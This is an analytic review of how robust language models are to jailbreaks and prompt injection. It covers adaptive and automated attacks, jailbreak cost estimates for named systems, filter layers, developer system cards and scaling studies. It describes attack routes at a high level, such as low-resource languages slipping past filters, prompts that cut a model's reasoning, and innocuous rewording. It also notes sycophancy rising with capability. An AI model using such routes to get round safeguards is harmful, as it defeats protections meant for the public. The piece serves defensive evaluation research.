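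Defences that pass fixed tests often fail once an attacker adapts to them, partly because training against known attacks may teach a model to resist only similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a pool of attacks that a gradient search kept updating as the model changed. Attacks of that kind succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models until then. But the training helped less against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. Similarly, Belinkov and Bisk had found that training on keyboard typos hardly helped with real mistakes.

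The training also slightly reduced the model's general ability. The model scored 6.0 on one test, while a comparable model without the training scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving general performance, which slightly overstates the result.

Adapting an attack over several messages can greatly change its success rate. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite. The longer test is evidently not always the harder one, so a careful tester needs both.

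Programs can run many more adaptive attacks than people can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. In tests like these, one model writes attacks on another and a grader scores the answers. People are still useful for finding kinds of attack that nobody has programmed.

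### How much effort an attack takes

When skilled attackers eventually defeat every system, success rates no longer distinguish the systems, but the time or money an attack required still can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two tests of leading systems released six months apart. In both, experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first test and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

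This is good evidence that the second system was harder to attack, but the 40-fold difference is not a precise measure of progress. Each of the two times comes from a single exercise and partly reflects luck. The experts defeated the first system by exploiting a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering it, whereas they had to develop a new attack for the second. Part of the difference may therefore be due to the first developer not having fixed a known problem.

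The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. They extracted prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have provided it. Souly and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks spoil answers is therefore a tendency of common methods, which experts with enough time can avoid. (The institute warns that a high rate of compliance may still not mean high risk, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.)

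Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, contrasts five hours of work to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have built extra filters for biology, and few people have innocent reasons to make the requests those filters block. Davies says that open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who has a model's parameters can easily train away its refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies to fix them.

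Cost estimates show a similar pattern for newer models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four systems reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate of $14,000 for these systems is a lower limit. This is consistent with the institute's record of defeating every system, because a better-funded attacker might have succeeded.

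The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, model capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

### The model and the filters around it

In a deployed system, the model may refuse a harmful request, a separate classifier may block the request or the answer, and the developer may detect the misuse later and close the user's account. OpenAI describes all of these safeguards in explaining how it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates count only refusals by the model itself.

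Filters can at least partly compensate for a weaker model. In a hypothetical example, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests a model fails to refuse would cut failures from 41% to 4.1% for Sol and from 8.5% to 0.85% for Astra. Real filters may help less, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

Sol's results suggest that much of its protection comes from the outer layers. The model failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, but FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak when it tested the safeguards as a whole. The comparison is loose because the tests used different requests, and a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a single success. Still, the product is probably harder to jailbreak than the model alone, so a test of one is a poor measure of the other.

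Filters, which are often smaller models than the one they protect, add a weakness in multilingual use. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the model understands a language that its filter doesn't. For example, a strong model could answer a harmful request in Zulu while the filter recognises neither the request nor the answer. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, nor would testing the whole system in English. The multilingual tests of open models usually leave out any filter that a product might add.

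### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests, which OpenAI ran without its production filters. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat GPT models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, a sensible check on whether the model had learned to resist only familiar attacks.

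Astra refused these prompts much more often than its predecessors did, but the comparison is biased in its favour. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower refusal rates are expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak those models. In the Last Translation Benchmark, the systems that contributors could see had the same disadvantage. If OpenAI also designed its cyber prompts to jailbreak earlier models, the rise from 59% to 91.5% exaggerates the improvement too.

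The adaptive test is more convincing. Attackers converse with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. These attackers were also absent from training. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the gains do not seem to come from refusing more requests overall.

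The size of the improvement against prompt injection depends on who wrote the attacks. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses for training. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

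In Anthropic's tests, its models had lower attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) republishes the results.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

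Sol's rate is 20.0% here and 27.0% in OpenAI's report, although both companies used the Gray Swan benchmark and allowed 15 attempts. They may have used different attacks or settings. Opus 5's 2.0% here and Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's report are therefore not directly comparable. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's 20.0%, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's 27.0%. This suggests, but does not prove, that Opus 5 was more robust than Astra.

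These figures also combine features of fixed and adaptive tests. People devised the attacks in a competition, where they could adapt them to the models they were attacking. The benchmark then replays a selection against other models. Its 15 attempts all come from these existing attacks, so a person who adapted 15 attempts to Opus 5 might succeed more often.

Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true rate may still be above zero, because a test of 129 scenarios would produce no successes about one time in twenty even if attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. Even a much lower rate could matter for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

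Developers' tests are hard for outsiders to check. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation and to analyse the results. An error by the model could have affected the measurements of its own safety, though this doesn't show that the results were wrong. Gray Swan's involvement reduces this problem for prompt injection, because the attacks come from outside the company. FAR.AI's comparison reduces it further, because one outside group tested competing systems under identical conditions and named those that failed.

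## Studies of whether robustness rises with model size and capability

In developers' reports, newer models are usually both more capable and more resistant to attacks than the ones they replace. Greater capability may not be the reason they resist attacks better, because between releases a developer may enlarge the model, change its training data, add safety examples, train it on known jailbreaks and put new filters around it. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and comparing the two releases cannot show which one does.

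Models of about equal capability can differ greatly in robustness. Vicuna-13B v1.5 and Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model share a base model, Llama 2 13B, and score about the same on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning (27% and 26%). Yet Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that Vicuna is notably easier to jailbreak than the Llama 2 chat models. The two models have the same size and pretraining, so the difference must come from what their developers did afterwards.

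Comparing successive models from one company can also give a misleading picture of how robustness changes with capability. Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks much better than expected from their capability, and that later Llama releases did not keep this advantage. They suspect that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too readily, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on attacks.

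Separating the causes requires experiments that change one factor at a time. Researchers can compare different sizes of model trained on the same data, the same model before and after training on attacks, or the same model with more and less time to reason. (The typo tests had no such control, which is why the gap between NLLB and M2M, two translation models of nearly equal size, remains unexplained.)

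### Model size alone

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models they tested, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are much more capable. However, the researchers estimate that the smallest trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion, so differences in robustness between them may not be due to size alone.

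Most of the tests were classification tasks, because very small models can learn to choose between two labels but cannot write useful answers. The researchers trained each model on up to six tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. They also gave harmful requests from StrongREJECT to the chat versions of Qwen2.5.

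The attacks added a short string of mostly meaningless text to the input. One drew the string at random, one (GCG) improved it step by step using the model's gradients, and one (BEAST) built it piece by piece without gradients. Attack success rates again count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the results of GCG against Pythia models of increasing size on three of the tasks.

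| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Attack success as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spotting spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | is higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Comparing word lengths | 87.6% | 96.0% | shows no benefit from size |

Higher clean accuracy did not reliably make models more robust. Clean accuracy rose by 9.4 points on film reviews and 8.4 points on word lengths, but the larger models were harder to attack only on film reviews.

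The Qwen2.5 results were even less clear. Larger models seemed more robust on film reviews and on choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam, and not clearly on choosing the more helpful conversation. The helpfulness task is a poor test of robustness because the smallest and largest Qwen models chose correctly only 67% and 71% of the time before any attack, when guessing would give 50%. The models probably only narrowly favoured many of their correct answers, so any disturbance could flip them.

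On the harmful requests, by contrast, each Qwen model was more robust than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. This is plausible but untested, because they did not include chat models without safety training.

The advantage of the larger chat models may be greater than measured. The researchers attacked each model only on requests it had refused before the attack, which were 56% of the requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model probably refused mainly the most blatant requests, which would also be the hardest to make it answer.

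Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably make a model more robust. The injection contest had already suggested this, because the largest models did worse than medium-sized ones, but the effect of size is easier to separate from differences in training with the Pythia models.

### What extra effort gains the attacker

Attackers, unlike defenders who simply enlarge their models, gained steadily from extra computing power. Let *p* be the attack success rate and *k* the computing power spent on attacking one input. Howe and colleagues fitted their results with

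log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* log *k* + *b*.

While *p* is small, this makes *p* roughly proportional to *k*<sup>*a*</sup>. To double the success rate, an attacker needs four times the computing power if *a* is 0.5 and sixteen times if *a* is 0.25.

Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so attackers gained less from extra computing power. Spam was again an exception, since BEAST gained more from extra computing power against larger models in both families.

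Howe and colleagues express *k* as a fraction of the computing power used to pretrain the model, so a given number of attack steps is the same fraction for every size of Pythia. In absolute terms, a larger model always takes more computing power to attack, because the attacker has to run it. This gives some protection against an attacker with little money, but it does not mean that the model is better at recognising an attack.

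### Training on attack examples

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with the correct answers. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 inputs, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They then repeated the process on the updated model.

Adversarial training made models of every size tested more robust. On several tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On the spam task, making Pythia about fifty times larger had not helped, but adversarial training with 0.001% of the computing power used for pretraining cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

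Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or rose after adversarial training, but the researchers measured it only on the task each model was trained for. A spam classifier has no other abilities to lose, so this result does not show that adversarial training would preserve a general-purpose model's other abilities.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that smaller models used less in total. Larger models seem to have needed fewer examples largely because they started out more robust. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and larger ones that began more robust kept their lead without extending it.

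A real defender does not know which attack to train against. Howe and colleagues therefore also tested whether robustness carried over to attacks the models had not trained on:

- Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against BEAST, which is weaker.
- When the attacker inserted the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
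- When the attacker put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.
- Training against random strings gave small models some protection against the gradient attack, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less.

Larger models therefore generalise better from the attacks in their training, but only to fairly similar attacks. The third result is rather discouraging, because an attacker can easily move the string from one end of the text to the other.

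### Whether attack or defence gains more from computing power

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this rises with the compute used for adversarial training. When they plotted both on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed.

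If the slope is 0.5 and the defender quadruples the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker only has to double its own compute to keep the success rate at 2%. If the attacker also quadruples its compute, the rate rises above 2%. So at any given model size studied, the attacker gains more than the defender when both increase their compute by the same factor.

If the defender can also enlarge the model, the curve shifts in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters. Part of the shift also occurs because larger models take more compute to run, and the defender needs that extra compute too, to serve every ordinary user.

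The slopes do not show who is ahead now, either. A developer can protect every copy of a model by running adversarial training once, whereas an attacker needs compute for each input, so a defender can use far more compute. But the calculation assumes that the defender trained against the right attack, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was unfamiliar. It also leaves out filters and other defences that a commercial product may have.

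### Longer reasoning with the same model

Reasoning time is easier to isolate than size, because testers can vary it in a single model. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models that are no longer current. They asked each model for different amounts of reasoning and ran the same attacks at each level, without training the models to resist those attacks.

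| Test | What the attacker wants | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with a passage the model must ignore | a particular wrong answer | success tends towards zero, sometimes after rising at first |
| Questions answered from a web page | a particular word, through instructions planted in the page | success falls to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with well-known jailbreaks | a harmful answer | robustness rises almost steadily |
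| Harmful requests that an adaptive attacker rewords | a harmful answer | little sign of improvement |
| Harmful requests about the past, after many examples of compliance | a harmful answer | no clear improvement |

The first two tests resemble the prompt injections in the translation experiments. However, the maths prompt explicitly told the model to disregard a marked passage, while the simplest translation prompts left it unclear whether the planted instruction came from the user. When the rule was clear, more reasoning helped the model follow it. On some maths problems, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, because with very little reasoning the model could not work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted, such as seven times the right one.

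The third test combines 60 harmful requests with 35 jailbreaks and scores the model only on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. The improvement is therefore in the model's near-worst performance, at least against jailbreaks that were already public.

In the fourth test, an attacking model had up to 25 attempts to reword each request and learned from its failures. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed any sign of harmful intent and asked for general information, which OpenAI's policies allow, but the grader compared the answer with the original harmful request.

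This is probably right for many of the answers, and the published examples support it. But it means the test cannot show that reasoning helps against such an attacker. A person with bad intentions who gets useful information by asking innocently has succeeded even if the model broke no rule, and giving the model more time to apply the rules does not change what they permit.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels, and the share that worked fell from 36% at the lowest level to 19% at the highest. Most of that drop came at the lower levels, since adjacent levels among the top three differed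 by only about one prompt in 80.

Longer reasoning made the model roughly twice as hard for people to jailbreak, but at every level of reasoning they still found the 20 successful prompts the researchers asked for.

### When more reasoning does not help

An attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made attacks on o1-mini much more successful, though it had less effect on o1-preview. A developer can at least monitor for requests that produce unusually little reasoning.

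Unusually long reasoning can be a warning sign too. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. This does not mean that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing input could both prolong the reasoning and lead the model astray. It does mean that a high average level of reasoning is compatible with poor results on individual inputs. (With typos, GPT-5.4 even lost more accuracy when it reasoned for longer.)

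In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only if the attacker cannot see the reasoning. If the attacker can see it, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

The likely reason is that a model can write something harmful while deciding to refuse, and longer reasoning creates more opportunities for this. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of revealing something it should not. The chance of at least one such leak is about 10% over 100 independent steps and 63% over 1,000. Longer reasoning could therefore make an application less robust if it shows users the full reasoning, even if the same length helps an application that hides it. Wu and colleagues warn that hiding the reasoning is not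 a complete solution, because attackers may be able to extract it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. In its experiments, weaker attacks, which kept the inputs closer to the training data, let less robust models benefit too. If this is correct, adversarial training and longer reasoning are separate causes of robustness, but their effects are not additive, and a developer could not make up for poor safety training by letting the model reason for longer.

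That would fit the conditions Zaremba and colleagues set out: a model has to tell instructions from data, there have to be rules for what it may do, it has to know those rules, and it has to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last condition.

### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can use language models too, and experiments that keep the attacker fixed don't account for improvements in those models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore varied both the attacker and the target. They used 22 open models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse, and 29 models as targets, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attacker used four published automated jailbreaking methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

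More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Attack success fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues use odds. A score of 80% has odds of 4, because 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a score of 50% has odds of 1. They define the capability gap as the natural logarithm of the attacker's odds minus that of the target's. They fitted a line for each target, and the median line is

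ln(odds of a successful attack) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 50% and a target that scores 80%, the gap is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. The right-hand side is about −3.19, which corresponds to a success rate of 4%. The table gives the predicted success rates when the attacker and the target each score 50% or 80%.

| | Target scores 50% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 50% | 31% | 4% |
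| Attacker scores 80% | 83% | 31% |

Replacing the weaker target model with the stronger one cuts the attack success rate from 31% to 4% if the attacker stays the same. If the attacker then improves as much as the target did, the rate returns to 31%, and users are no safer than they were before either side improved. The stronger model is still the better choice, because the improved attacker would succeed against the weaker one 83% of the time.

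As the 83% also shows, a system that nobody updates can become easier to attack, because its behaviour stays the same while anyone can download a better open model to attack it with. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems when a much stronger open model appears. Each successful jailbreak may also do more harm on a stronger target, because the target keeps more of its capability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 7.7%.

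The exact cancellation in the example occurs partly because the formula assumes that only the gap between the attacker's and target's capabilities matters. The evidence is stronger for the attacker's effect than for the target's. Panfilov and colleagues compared many attackers against the same target, which isolates the attacker's contribution fairly well. But the targets are released models, so the more capable ones may also have had better safety training, which could account for their robustness.

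The early Llama models show this problem. They resisted even much stronger attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues left all of them out of the median line because the formula fitted them poorly. For these models, Meta's safety training mattered more than the capability gap between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues say the computing power spent on safety training would be a better measure of defence, but developers rarely publish that figure.

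They also use the line to predict that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass people, representing a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Exam scores are a doubtful measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, especially since attackers' success in the experiments correlated more with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. People can also reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, which the automated attacks did not do, and they can use AI tools themselves. The prediction therefore applies best to a person who does neither.

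### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Another approach is to compare many models and see whether the more capable ones score better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. To measure capability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted combination that varies most across the models. They use this combination, which accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, as a capability score.

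They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Higher scores on every safety benchmark mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
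| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | ethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a general gain in capability as progress on safety. A higher TruthfulQA score, for example, may mostly reflect that a model knows more facts. The last row is a clear case of safety worsening as capability rises, since the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

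Small differences in what a benchmark measures can change the result. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrong behaviour, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it behaves, and their scores correlate with capability in opposite directions.

Later papers cite *Safetywashing* for what look like opposite conclusions about jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between robustness to jailbreaks and pretraining compute. Panfilov and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between capability and the success of human-like jailbreaks, which would mean that more capable models are more robust to them. Both could be true if the figures refer to different kinds of attack. An average over all jailbreaks would hide that difference, so claims about robustness to jailbreaks should specify the attacks.

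### What a correlation across models can hide

The correlation between capability and robustness across models can even have the opposite sign from the effect of making any one model more capable. In this invented example, two developers each release three models.

| Developer | Capability scores | Harmful requests refused under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| B | 70, 80, 90 | 80%, 75%, 70% |

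Each developer's models become less robust as they become more capable. Across all six models, however, the correlation between capability and robustness is positive, at 0.54, because Developer B has more capable models and also spends more on safety. The trend within each developer suggests that its next, more capable model would be less safe, despite the positive overall correlation.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much models differ. If each more capable model resisted one more attack in a thousand than the last, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the improvement would hardly matter. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, and note that MACHIAVELLI scores changed little between models despite the moderate correlation. The slope in the WMT 2024 injection tests is also shallow.

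How closely robustness tracks capability also depends on the range of models tested. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how easily attackers could jailbreak the target models, excluding the four early Llama models. In the UK AI Security Institute's competition data, the figure was less than 10%.

The competition used human attackers instead of language models, but the difference in targets probably matters at least as much. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to leading commercial systems. A competition is likely to concentrate on strong models, whose capability varies much less and so can explain less of the difference in their robustness. It could therefore be true both that a leading model is usually much harder to jailbreak than a very small one and that a buyer choosing between two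 leading models learns little about their robustness from their scores on capability benchmarks.
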